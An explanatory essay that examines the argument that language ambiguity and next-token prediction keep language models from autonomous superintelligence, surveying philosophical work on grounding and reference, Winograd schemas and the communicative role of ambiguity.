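# Language models as autonomous intelligence: ambiguity, retrieval and the evidence from working agents

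## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

The sentence "Eliminate the target with a bomb" can be an order to bomb a target or an order to eliminate whichever target is carrying a bomb. A person or a language model that receives it has to work out which one the speaker meant. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their makers now also let them write and run software, send messages and operate computers.

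Some critics argue that language models are poor candidates for autonomous superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task and needs no step-by-step direction. They say that natural language is too ambiguous to specify meanings or goals precisely, and that a system built to predict text can only find and rearrange what people have already written. Defenders answer that models already plan, program and finish jobs that take a skilled person hours, so the critics' argument must contain a mistake.

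### From predicting text to acting

Developers make a language model in stages. The first, pre-training, uses a very large body of mostly human text, split into tokens (words or parts of words). The model takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 1/2, the penalty is 1 bit; if it was 1/1,024, the penalty is 10 bits. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce this penalty slightly. The process repeats over an enormous number of tokens. No one gives the model definitions of words, so whatever it learns about the difference between a river bank and a savings bank, it learns because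 the difference helps to predict the neighbouring words.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the token sequences that scored well. The score may reflect which answer human raters preferred, or whether a piece of code passed its tests. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) credits feedback from human raters, together with training on computer code, with some real gains in reasoning, though it also describes the resulting models as fragile under small changes that would not trouble a person. Reinforcement learning matters to the dispute because "it predicts the next word" still describes the mechanism but no longer fully describes the training. The model still emits one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but those probabilities now reflect what earned a high score as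 well as what a human writer would have put next.

A language model on its own only produces output such as text. To make it act, developers wrap it in a harness, ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness places the user's request in the model's input, along with a list of tools and the format for calling each one. When the output contains a correctly formatted call, the harness carries it out, adds the result, such as a web page or an error message, to the input and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it. A language model in such a loop is an agent. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (Freestone, 2026), a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, lists four ways an agent can act on an English request: it can write code, call another program, operate the user's computer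 or send messages to people. In the first three, the agent has to turn a loose English sentence into something exact, such as a line of code, a filled-in field or a click.

### What a sentence can leave open

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "ambiguous" for a word or phrase with more than one meaning. In *Ambiguity*, Bach (1998) lists vagueness and inexplicitness among the things people mistake for ambiguity. The table separates the cases that matter here.

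| Kind | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical ambiguity | "She walked to the bank." | Which sense of "bank": the river's edge or the place that keeps money |
| Syntactic ambiguity | "Eliminate the target with a bomb." | Whether "with a bomb" goes with the eliminating or with the target |
| Scope ambiguity | "No student solved exactly two problems." | Whether no student had a total of two, or exactly two problems went unsolved by everyone |
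| Referential ambiguity | "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." | What "it" stands for |
| Vagueness | "He is tall." | The height at which tallness begins |
| Underspecification | "Book me a flight to Melbourne." | The day, the price and the airline |

Ambiguity and vagueness call for different remedies. Anyone who knows how trophies and suitcases work can tell what "it" refers to without asking, but no amount of knowledge reveals the height at which someone becomes tall, because there isn't one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) explains that with an ambiguous term, a reader must choose among separate meanings, while with a vague term, the reader knows the meaning but must decide whether it applies to a case. Some words are both ambiguous and vague. "Harmful" may mean physically, emotionally or reputationally harmful, and even after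 a reader chooses emotional harm, many borderline cases remain.

Underspecification is different again, because none of the sentence's readings supply the missing detail. Freestone imagines a user who asks an agent for an economy flight next Wednesday at around 7. "Next Wednesday" has two readings, and "around 7" is vague. The request also leaves out other details the agent will need, and the user hasn't said whether the agent may guess them.

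Howe and Yampolskiy (2021) argue in *Impossibility of Unambiguous Communication as a Source of Failure in AI Systems* that people could not remove all this ambiguity, and they give examples from each level of language. In phonology, the sounds of speech, "recognize speech" sounds much like "wreck a nice beach". The sentence about the bomb is an example from syntax, where other sentences mislead only for a moment. After "Because Bill drinks wine", a reader cannot yet tell whether wine is what Bill drinks or the subject of the next clause. Semantics, the level of meaning, includes problems of word sense, scope and reference. Pragmatics, the study of what speakers do with their words, includes irony and sarcasm, where the sentence is clear enough but the speaker's intention is not.

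They then offer a more formal argument, which models a conversation as a chain with two states, ambiguous and unambiguous, where each utterance is one step. An unambiguous conversation stays unambiguous with probability β and becomes ambiguous with probability 1 − β. An ambiguous one stays ambiguous with probability α and becomes unambiguous with probability 1 − α. All four probabilities are above zero. A conversation that starts unambiguous therefore stays that way through n further utterances with probability βⁿ. If β is 0.99, that is about 37% after 100 utterances and roughly 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. The probability approaches zero as n grows, so ambiguity is bound to appear eventually.

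The mathematics is correct, but the result is weaker than the title suggests. Most of the conclusion is contained in the assumption that every utterance carries some risk of ambiguity. The same chain gives the long-run share of ambiguous utterances, which is (1 − β) / ((1 − α) + (1 − β)). If β stays at 0.99 and each further utterance has a nine in ten chance of clearing up an ambiguity, so that α is 0.1, the share is about 1.1%. Ambiguity may therefore be impossible to rule out and still be rare and brief. The proof also applies equally to two people talking and to a person talking with a machine. Howe and Yampolskiy don't themselves conclude that ambiguity will keep machines from becoming intelligent. They had early models in mind, BERT and GPT-2, which they thought easy to fool, but they worry that human-level AI might write ambiguous contracts and headlines on purpose.

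### The argument, step by step

Put as premises and conclusions, the sceptical case runs:

1. Natural language is ambiguous.
2. Language models learn from natural language, and people instruct them in it.
3. So language models cannot fix what words mean or what goal an instruction sets.
4. By design, language models can only retrieve and recombine what people have written.
5. So language models will not become autonomous superintelligence.

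The first two steps are empirical. Step 1 is true. Step 2 is largely true, but it leaves out the code in the training data. It also omits reinforcement learning, where a model can learn from whether a program passes its tests.

Step 3 does not follow from the earlier steps. Children also learn an ambiguous language and take instructions in it, and they end up knowing what "bank" means. To reach step 3, the sceptic must also assume that learners need something besides text to settle meanings, and that models lack it. That something might be sensation. In *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language*, Thorbecke (2026) grants that models have turned out far better grounded than early critics expected, but recalls how Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, felt water running over her hand while her teacher spelled the word into her palm. Whether a learner needs to connect words with sensations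 in this way is partly a conceptual question about what meaning is, and partly an empirical one about what text alone can teach.

"Cannot fix" is also ambiguous. It could mean that models sometimes pick the wrong reading, which is true of people too, or that they never arrive at a definite reading, which looks false. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe nearly the opposite fault, in which a model meets a term with several legitimate interpretations and settles on one without the argument people would have had about it. In one of their cases, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts". Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens, but their cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't settle on a meaning at all. Ambiguity can also be useful. In the computer simulations in *Ambiguity Can Compensate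 for Semantic Differences in Human-AI Communication*, a moderately ambiguous code helped when the two sides used words differently.

Step 4 mixes a fact about mechanism with a question of definition. If recombination is defined loosely, every new theorem is a recombination of old symbols, so the step is also true of mathematicians and shows nothing about machines. If "retrieve" means reproducing stored text nearly word for word, experiments can test the claim. The interesting versions fall between these two definitions. One treats a model as a cultural technology, closer to a library than to a mind. Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, accepts that computers make discoveries where the data are clean or the rules fixed, but denies that they can do the part of science in which a community of researchers coins new language for problems nobody foresaw.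 *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a different claim about design, that models will go on inventing facts and reasoning badly however far developers scale them up. This would mean the error rate can't fall below some minimum, but it would not show that the correct answers are only retrieved.

The move to step 5 also assumes that superintelligence requires whatever steps 3 and 4 rule out, and that nothing around the model can supply it. The second assumption is easy to miss because step 4 is about models, while the systems that act are agents. At least one critic, who writes the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, has noticed this difference and is "stepping back" from the phrase "stochastic parrot" when describing agents, preferring "stochastic flocks". The earlier phrase is a well-known label for language models from a 2021 paper.

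Steps 1 to 3 make an ambiguity claim and step 4 makes a design claim. Refuting one would not refute the other, though people often treat them as a single claim. A model trained only on a formal language in which every symbol had one meaning would face no ambiguity, but it would still predict the next token, so the design claim would still apply. A machine built on wholly different principles and given orders in English would still face the two readings of the sentence about the bomb. Freestone holds the ambiguity claim without relying on the design claim, because he expects the models to improve and the language not to, which makes English the bottleneck. Collins's objection would apply even if every sentence had exactly one meaning.

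### The reply from working systems

The counterargument starts from what working agents do. They take requests in ordinary English, break them into steps, write code that runs and correct it when it fails. A system that could not settle what words mean, or what a request was for, could do this only by luck. So either step 3 is false, or competent action does not require fixing meanings in the sceptic's sense. And if everything these agents do is recombination, then recombination can do much more than the word "only" suggests, and the sceptic needs to explain its limits.

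This is a good argument against the strong sceptical case. Even writers who stress the models' limits accept its starting point. *Liquid Interfaces* (2026) describes models that plan, call tools and coordinate other systems, though it also says that scaling leaves several of their weaknesses in place. But the argument is weaker against a sceptic who predicts a ceiling somewhere above present performance, because even doing a day's programming well is some way from exceeding the best people at nearly everything. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that models carry out many long, complicated tasks without oversight but are often unreliable on them.

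Salvaggio (2026) also objects to the evidence. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* is a reply to a commentary in *Nature* arguing that language models already have general intelligence because they perform well across a broad range of tasks. Salvaggio answers that engineers built these systems to produce the outward signs of intelligence, so treating those signs as proof is circular. That seems right about fluent conversation, but much less so about software, which works or fails whatever impression its author makes. And a sceptic who accepts the performance and denies only the thought behind it has given up the prediction in step 5, which was about what these systems will be able to do.

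### Three senses of "autonomous"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "autonomous", which covers at least three capacities.

*Working unaided* means finishing a task without step-by-step direction. Agents already do this, with mixed reliability. The length of the tasks they complete is directly relevant only to this one of the three.

On *choosing goals*, Brock (2025), in *LLMs Are Universal Translators, Not Universal Thinkers*, compares language models to the translating device in *Star Trek*, which puts the captain's words into an alien language but has no say in what he tells the aliens. Freestone similarly treats an agent's actions as following from somebody's command. The translator comparison fits less well when a command is broad, because an agent told to raise a company's sales has to adopt dozens of smaller goals that nobody gave it, and a translator doesn't do this. The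 sceptic can still fairly say that a person set the overall aim. It is unclear how that affects step 5, since a system could outdo every human expert while working only on what people asked of it.

*Learning from experience* is the sceptics' strongest point. According to Transformer, a model's weights are frozen once training ends. An agent can use what is in its current input, and a harness can save notes for it to read later, but ordinary use doesn't change the network. Freestone gives the example of a user who defines a term to avoid ambiguity. A colleague would remember the definition, but the model loses it when the session closes. This limit comes from how developers currently train and release models, not from the ambiguity of English or next-token prediction. Freestone reports that AI companies regard continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from use, as one of their most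 valuable goals. He advises the Australian Army to keep models frozen until someone has invented adequate safety measures for continual learning.

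## Can a system trained on text know what words refer to?

Step 3 of the sceptical argument, that language models cannot fix what words mean, usually rests on words with several senses, such as "bank". A more radical argument applies to every word, including those with only one sense. Text consists of marks that occur near other marks, and nothing in the pattern seems to connect the mark "coconut" with coconuts. Philosophers call that connection reference, and grounding is whatever supplies it, such as perception, action or use. A system that had learned only the pattern could write faultlessly about coconuts without its words referring to anything.

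### Two worlds with the same statistics

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, states this argument unusually explicitly and calls it an inherent ambiguity barrier. His model of language has four parts. K is a finite set of concepts, a speaker's mental representations of things. W is a set of words, equal in number to the concepts. L maps each concept to its word, and its inverse maps each word back. The fourth part is a huge matrix of probabilities, whose entry P_ij is the chance that the next word is w_i when the context (the sentences so far) is c_j. People who grow up in a community learn all four parts. A language model starts with W, in the form of tokens, and learns only the matrix.

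Nissani then imagines two communities whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts. One might be human and the other a population of intelligent, talking ants. He argues in three steps that their texts could still be the same:

1. A concept set with N members exists, so a second, entirely different set with N members is possible. Each concept has exactly one word, so the vocabularies are also the same size.
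2. The human matrix exists, so the ants could have a matrix that equals it to within any small error.
3. Words are arbitrary marks, so the ants could use the same marks as the humans.

A model that learns the human matrix has also learned the ant matrix. If someone asks it what a word means, nothing it has learned favours the human concept over the ant one. Nissani concludes that a model's words are completely detached from concepts, and that no current model understands any of what it writes.

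The first two steps rest on a maxim Nissani takes from Kenneth Boulding, "what exists, is possible". That is enough for step 1 but not for step 2, because a community can't simply happen to have a certain matrix. On Nissani's own account, the probabilities result from the concepts and the relations among them. People write "melted" after "the ice" because ice melts. For the ants to have the same matrix, something in their world would have to be related to other things there as ice is to heat, water, winter and drinks, and the same would have to hold for every other word. The two worlds would have exactly the same structure and differ only in the things that stand in those relations. Such a second world may be possible, but the existence of ours doesn't show that it is.

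Even if it is possible, this shows only that a learner with just the matrix could not rule out the ants. Nissani allows that the probability may be tiny, but he still draws a conclusion about all models. To conclude that their words have no meaning, he needs the further premise that a learner understands a word only if its evidence excludes every possible rival. He also assumes that a model never learns K, because training sets only the matrix as its target. His opponents dispute this assumption because they think a network may have to build something like K to predict well.

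Nissani leaves out synonyms and homonyms to make L one-to-one, and he expects critics to object that such details matter. He agrees that the surrounding words determine a homonym's meaning, but would be "very surprised" if such quirks turned out to be the basis of understanding. Irregularities do matter in one way, because they make the pattern lopsided and therefore harder to match with a rival.

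### Hot, cold, fire and ice

If a body of text mentioned only soup, tea and bathwater, each described as "hot" half the time and "cold" half the time, swapping the two words throughout would leave its statistics unchanged. A learner could discover that "hot" and "cold" are different words of the same kind, but not which one refers to high temperatures. The table adds sentences about fire and ice, with invented probabilities.

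| Text so far | "hot" | "cold" | "hot" after the swap | "cold" after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup is" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Fire is" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "Ice is" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Only the soup row still holds after the swap. In general, a reshuffling π of the vocabulary is undetectable from text only if P(π(w) | π(c)) = P(w | c) for every word w and every context c. Someone could also swap "fire" and "ice" to fix the other two rows, but then the text would contain "fire floats on water", which would need its own fix. English text records so many asymmetric facts that two common words are unlikely to be perfectly interchangeable. Some pairs may come close. "Left" and "right", for example, would be nearly interchangeable if most people didn't write with their right hand.

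So a learner can tell from text that "hot" has a role no other word has, but not that heat fills that role, because something else fills it for Nissani's ants.

### The octopus and the coconut catapult

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that form alone is not enough to learn meaning. By form they mean the observable side of language, such as marks, sounds or bytes. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, so understanding an expression means recovering the intent.

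In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It can manage small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus doesn't know what ropes or coconuts are, so it replies only, "Cool idea, great job!" Later, A is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, and the octopus can't help. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on it.

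Bender and Koller use the story to make a conceptual claim, that the octopus's messages have meaning only because A reads it into them, and a prediction, that the octopus will eventually give itself away. They argue that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But that follows only if a system that learns from form alone can do no better than memorise replies. An octopus that had read thousands of accounts of sticks, knives and bears might work out something useful to say. Bender and Koller insist that the quantity of text makes no difference to their point. More text would not affect the conceptual claim, but it could greatly affect the prediction, and GPT-2's reply is poor evidence about models trained on far more.

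They also imagine asking a model to run a program when it has read all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but has never seen a program's inputs and outputs. They use this test, which they call ridiculous, to show that the training data lack what the task requires. They concede that real code includes unit tests, short checks that state what a program should return for a given input. A learner equipped to recognise these would have partial grounding.

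### What can be proved about ungrounded text

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much a perfect learner could learn from unit tests. The learner can ask only whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. After finitely many questions, it must have a representation of each expression that lets a program judge, in every context, which expressions are equal.

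The learner can do this if every expression has the same value in every context, as in simple arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that has the same value as the expression, and uses that string's position as the expression's meaning. "2+2" and "4" get the same position, and "5" gets another. The search always ends because it will eventually reach the expression itself.

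Merrill and colleagues then construct a family of languages in which no learner can succeed. Each language contains a hidden number m, and each program in it tests whether some number n is less than m. In one of the languages m is infinite, so the answer is always "true". Suppose the learner tries various values of n, the largest being 1,000, and always gets "true". Then m could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001, in which case the next value would give "false". However many values the learner tries, some finite m also fits all the answers.

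This impossibility result has little to do with the lack of eyes and hands. The learner is missing the number m, and someone who could run these programs only finitely many times would be stuck at the same point. Merrill and colleagues say the result would hold even if the learner's questions revealed what speakers intended. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find m by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of one million. The standard of success also allows no errors, which would disqualify human readers too. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect similar trouble there because, for instance, pronouns change their reference with context.

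### Do words need a speaker's intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and language models don't have such intentions. To support the first premise, they describe Sita, who mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying kind of bat and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is and naturally takes her to be talking about sports equipment, in which case her sentence would be true. Yet they think most people would say that she said something false. If so, her intention helped determine what "bat" meant.

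They extend the point to all words. Infinitely many possible languages could use the same marks, so a speaker must also latch on to the conventions of one of them. The speaker can do this unconsciously, by having concepts that correspond to the words and explain what the speaker says.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies the distinction between *speaker meaning* and *linguistic meaning* to this debate. Speaker meaning is what someone intends to communicate, and linguistic meaning is what an expression means in the language generally. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's output has either. They thus reject the natural view that models lack speaker meaning but produce English sentences that keep their usual meaning. They compare a model's output with the trail of an ant that happens to crawl through the sand in the shape of an English sentence.

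Their second premise, which rests on how models work, is less convincing than the story about Sita. They argue that tokens often don't coincide with words, and that "bat" enters the network as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. They also argue that training rewards only prediction, so if a model has implicit beliefs, these are beliefs about which tokens follow which. But the vector is the same only at the input. Later layers change it using the neighbouring words, which is how a model can choose between senses. And training rewards more than prediction when it includes reinforcement learning.

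The first premise has opponents too. Semantic externalists hold that facts outside a speaker's head determine what words refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from the externalists Mandelkern and Linzen, in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim, she says something false about him, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. A model picked up the name from the same people, so perhaps its "Peano" refers to him too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that to borrow a name, one must intend to use it as others do. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed it.

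Cappelen and Dever, also externalists, require no such intention. They hold that a system's word can denote whatever was the dominant cause of the information the system received with that word in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that most effects do not represent their causes. They add that if a famous boxer was the dominant cause of a model's vector for "Muhammad", then on this view the name would refer to the boxer even when the model was telling another Muhammad his credit score.

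Others agree that models lack communicative intentions but think that the words they produce may still have meaning. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) applies theories from Gareth Evans, for whom a name's meaning depends partly on a community's naming practice, and Ruth Millikan, for whom a word's meaning depends on its history of reproduction. The words that models copy already have such practices and histories behind them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's vectors can be about things in the world, such as dogs or rainstorms, under two conditions. They draw these conditions from theories on which what a state represents depends on the function it has acquired. Experiments on models will not settle which of these theories of reference is correct.

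### The same doubt about people

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that reference is just as undetermined for human speakers. PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* summarises his simplest version, in which reshuffling the world's objects makes a person's word "cat" apply to something else, such as cherries. Suppose a cat called Tibbles is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. Without changing the world, we can reinterpret the language so that "Tibbles" names the cherry and every predicate applies to the cherry exactly when it used to apply to Tibbles, and vice versa. "Tibbles is a cat" and "Tibbles is on the mat" are still true, because "is a cat" and "is on the mat" now apply to the cherry. If the whole language is reinterpreted this way, every true sentence stays true and every false one stays false. Someone with a complete list of the truths therefore couldn't work out from it what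 "Tibbles" names.

*Models and Reality* (Putnam, 1980) argues that even the total use of a language doesn't fix one intended interpretation, although people can look at the cat as well as use sentences about it. The argument relies on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which implies that a theory of uncountably many things (too many to list, even in an infinite list), if written in the standard language of first-order logic, also has an interpretation with only countably many. Putnam adds all the measurements anyone will ever make to the rest of science and shows that unintended interpretations survive, most clearly for the mathematical notion of a set. Adding what people would have observed in other circumstances doesn't help, since the words for those circumstances also need an interpretation.

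If he is right, Nissani's barrier applies to people as well as models. Nissani exempts people because they learn K and L as well as the words. But human concepts are brain states, and one can ask what makes a brain state about cats rather than about something else with the same role. If a model's words fail to refer just because a rival interpretation is possible, then people's words fail to refer for the same reason.

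Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, including Putnam, who meant the argument to reduce metaphysical realism to absurdity. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, he held that within a language "chair" simply refers to chairs, and that the question of how to single out an interpretation makes no sense. David Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox*, took the argument to refute global descriptivism, the idea that descriptions could fix what all words refer to at once. Descriptions can still introduce a few new words at a time if other words already refer.

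If people's words refer, something other than the fit between sentences and facts must make them refer, perhaps causal contact, intention or a word's history in a community. A sceptic who says, as Bender and Koller do, that models lack the necessary ingredient needs to show what it is, and the example of the ants is not enough to do that. If the ingredient is a word's history, models inherit it with their training text.

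### Matching words and pictures without labels

In Bender and Koller's third thought experiment, a model is trained on a large amount of English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. Someone then shows it a photograph and asks how many dogs are jumping. They think the model could not learn to answer, because the data contain no link between the word "dog" and actual dogs.

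Søgaard, a critic of the octopus argument, thinks the link between words and what they refer to may be recoverable from structure. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye summarise his view, the vectors in a language model have nearly the same arrangement as those for other languages, and as perceptual and physical spaces. Each word in a model is a point, and words used in similar contexts lie close together. A system that sorts photographs by appearance also arranges them as points. If the distances in the two arrangements correspond, a program can rotate one to fit the other and match each word to a kind of picture. This should work when the arrangements are lopsided enough to fit together in only one way, since symmetrical ones fit in several.

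Researchers can test a version of Bender and Koller's thought experiment by taking word vectors from a text model and picture vectors from an image model, withholding every caption, and counting how many words a program pairs with the right pictures. Random guessing would get one pair right on average, regardless of the number of words. If a program reliably did much better, text would contain enough information to identify what words refer to once the learner had pictures to match them with. The text model still would not have referred to dogs before the pictures were added, at least on theories that require causal contact.

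Bender and Koller discuss a similar case in translation, where models have learned to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any paired sentences. They grant that if these models became as accurate as ones trained on paired sentences, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding, and if they can give that reply to any result, no translation score could count against their conclusion.

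Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to Søgaard that structure never determines what it is the structure of. For example, the truth table for "and" equally describes an electrical gate with high and low voltages. Their point is fair for a table with four rows, but far fewer of the things anyone could find will fit a structure with tens of thousands of unequal relations. Putnam's reshuffling still always produces an artificial alternative.

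Developers can also supply the links between words and things directly. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with photographs or records of interaction, to the extent that these data reflect what people meant. A model trained on captioned pictures has the pairings of words and images that their octopus lacked. An agent that runs a Java program and reads the result has the inputs and outputs missing from their Java test. Tool results ground only part of the vocabulary, and they ground "file" and "error" better than "coconut". Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably consider neither pictures nor tool results sufficient, because they think a network can't know whether its vectors encode sentences, images or the brain activity of a fish.

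### What missing reference would prevent

The sceptical case needs step 3 to support a conclusion about what models will be able to do, but much of the argument about reference doesn't support one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the usefulness of language models unquestionable, and explain it by saying that readers give the output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model outputs a sentence about bats, the reader takes "bat" to stand for the animal and learns something true. On this account, a model could produce the cure for a disease without meaning anything by it. Nissani's barrier wouldn't affect performance either, since the model produces the same sentences whichever world they describe.

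The same is true when an agent acts. Suppose an agent is asked to delete last year's invoices, and it finds and deletes the right files. Philosophers may disagree about whether "invoice" referred to anything in its output, but the invoices have been deleted either way. The disagreement does affect how people should describe what they get from models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that if the outputs assert nothing, they are not testimony, and it is then unclear how a reader gains knowledge by relying on them.

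Bender and Koller's prediction concerns performance. They expect a system without grounding to fail at tasks that require it to match words with things. This is plausible in some cases for a system trained only on text. It might describe a coconut perfectly but be unable to pick one out of a pile through a camera, because nobody had connected the camera's signals with its words. This would limit what the system could do, but the limit comes from missing data, and training on labelled images could remove much of it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that intelligence also requires learning from the physical world on a much larger scale, but that is a separate question from whether the word "coconut" refers to anything.

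## Can models tell which meaning a speaker intends?

A translation program can be useful whether or not its words refer to anything, but it has to choose the right ones. If a speaker says "pen" and means a playpen, the program shouldn't translate it as "plume", the French word for a writing pen. Bar-Hillel (1960) built a famous argument on this ambiguity in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, Little John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Anyone who knows English well takes the pen to be a playpen, usually without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

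Bar-Hillel was attacking an idea from Warren Weaver's 1949 memorandum, which had prompted much of the early research on machine translation. Weaver suggested that a reader who could see N words on either side of an ambiguous word could settle its meaning, if N was large enough. Bar-Hillel answered that this holds only for intelligent readers. The story about John doesn't mention the size of anything. Readers supply that themselves, because they know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen.

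Colleagues asked Bar-Hillel why nobody could give the machine this knowledge. He thought the idea "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, without having stored any of these further facts. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might make such inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would. Masterman (1959), answering an earlier version of the argument, defended the lower target of "reasonably idiomatic" translation.

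Bar-Hillel was right that the neighbouring words don't contain the answer, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write the encyclopedia. Besides the paragraph about John, a pre-trained model can draw on what it learned from all the training text about toddlers, toy boxes and inkstands. People can test whether it learned enough to choose the right sense of "pen".

### The trophy and the suitcase

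In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" is the suitcase. The program sees one of the two sentences and has to say what the pronoun refers to. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, two of whom helped to build the challenge, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022).

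Simple tricks fail because the sentences come in pairs. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. The rules also exclude pairs that a program could solve from the words alone. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is excluded because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast is excluded because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

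At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first system to do so on the original collection scored 57.1% in 2018. The best score rose to 72.5% by May 2019 and 90.1% by that November, or about 27 mistakes on the standard set of 273 sentences.

Interpreting the trophy sentence requires the same knowledge as interpreting the box in the pen, namely what fits inside what. Bar-Hillel's claim about every imaginable program is therefore very hard to defend. But Kocijan and colleagues don't think that the winning systems had common sense. These were language models with extra training on similar problems, and such a model might use a fact about sizes to interpret a pronoun but fail to use it when planning how to load a van. The test was also narrow. Schemas are hard to write (Davis managed about three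 an hour), so the collection covers few topics. Each schema also names both things the pronoun could refer to, while people often use pronouns for things they haven't named, as in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home." Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would produce ingenious brute-force methods without making progress on the problem of understanding.

That caution about common sense is fair, but the question here is only whether a machine can find the intended reading of a short sentence, and the scores are direct evidence that it usually can. Kocijan and colleagues also admit they had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve pronouns because people seem to use it. If that assumption was wrong, a model could lack common sense and still be able to tell what "it" means.

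### Why speakers leave things out

The linguist Noam Chomsky has cited ambiguity as a sign that language isn't well designed for communication, since a well-designed system would prevent misunderstandings. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that he has this backwards. They measure a listener's uncertainty about the intended meaning by its entropy:

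H[M] = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

Here M is the set of possible meanings, P(m) is the probability that the speaker intends meaning m, and the result is in bits. If the two senses of "pen" are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the story about John makes the playpen 99% likely, the entropy falls to −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, which is about 0.014 + 0.066, or 0.08 bits. The context has removed 92% of the uncertainty, so a separate, unambiguous word for each kind of pen would give listeners little new information.

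In general, H[M|C], the average uncertainty about meaning once the listener knows the context C, is lower than H[M] whenever context is informative about meaning. An efficient language carries only the information that context leaves out, so its words look ambiguous out of context, as in a dictionary. Piantadosi and colleagues add that ambiguity lets speakers reuse words that are short and easy to say. Pilots make the opposite trade-off when they spell with words like "Bravo", which takes longer to say than "B" but is harder to mishear.

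The linguist Peter Svenonius replies in *Language is only used for communication* that they have misunderstood Chomsky, who was talking about language as a biological capacity for structured computation. The inequality holds whatever language evolved for, even if he is right about Chomsky. It also weakens the sceptic's argument from ambiguity. Natural language is ambiguous, but much of the ambiguity exists because listeners can cope with it.

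The proof requires that speaker and listener have nearly the same expectations about language and the world and are equally good at using context. Bar-Hillel's computer didn't meet this condition. The writer relied on readers to know the size of a toy box, but the computer lacked that information, so a full bit of ambiguity remained and it would guess wrong half the time. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing has picked up many of the expectations that writers rely on, but it will do worse where a speaker relies on something few people have written down, such as what "the usual place" means to two old friends.

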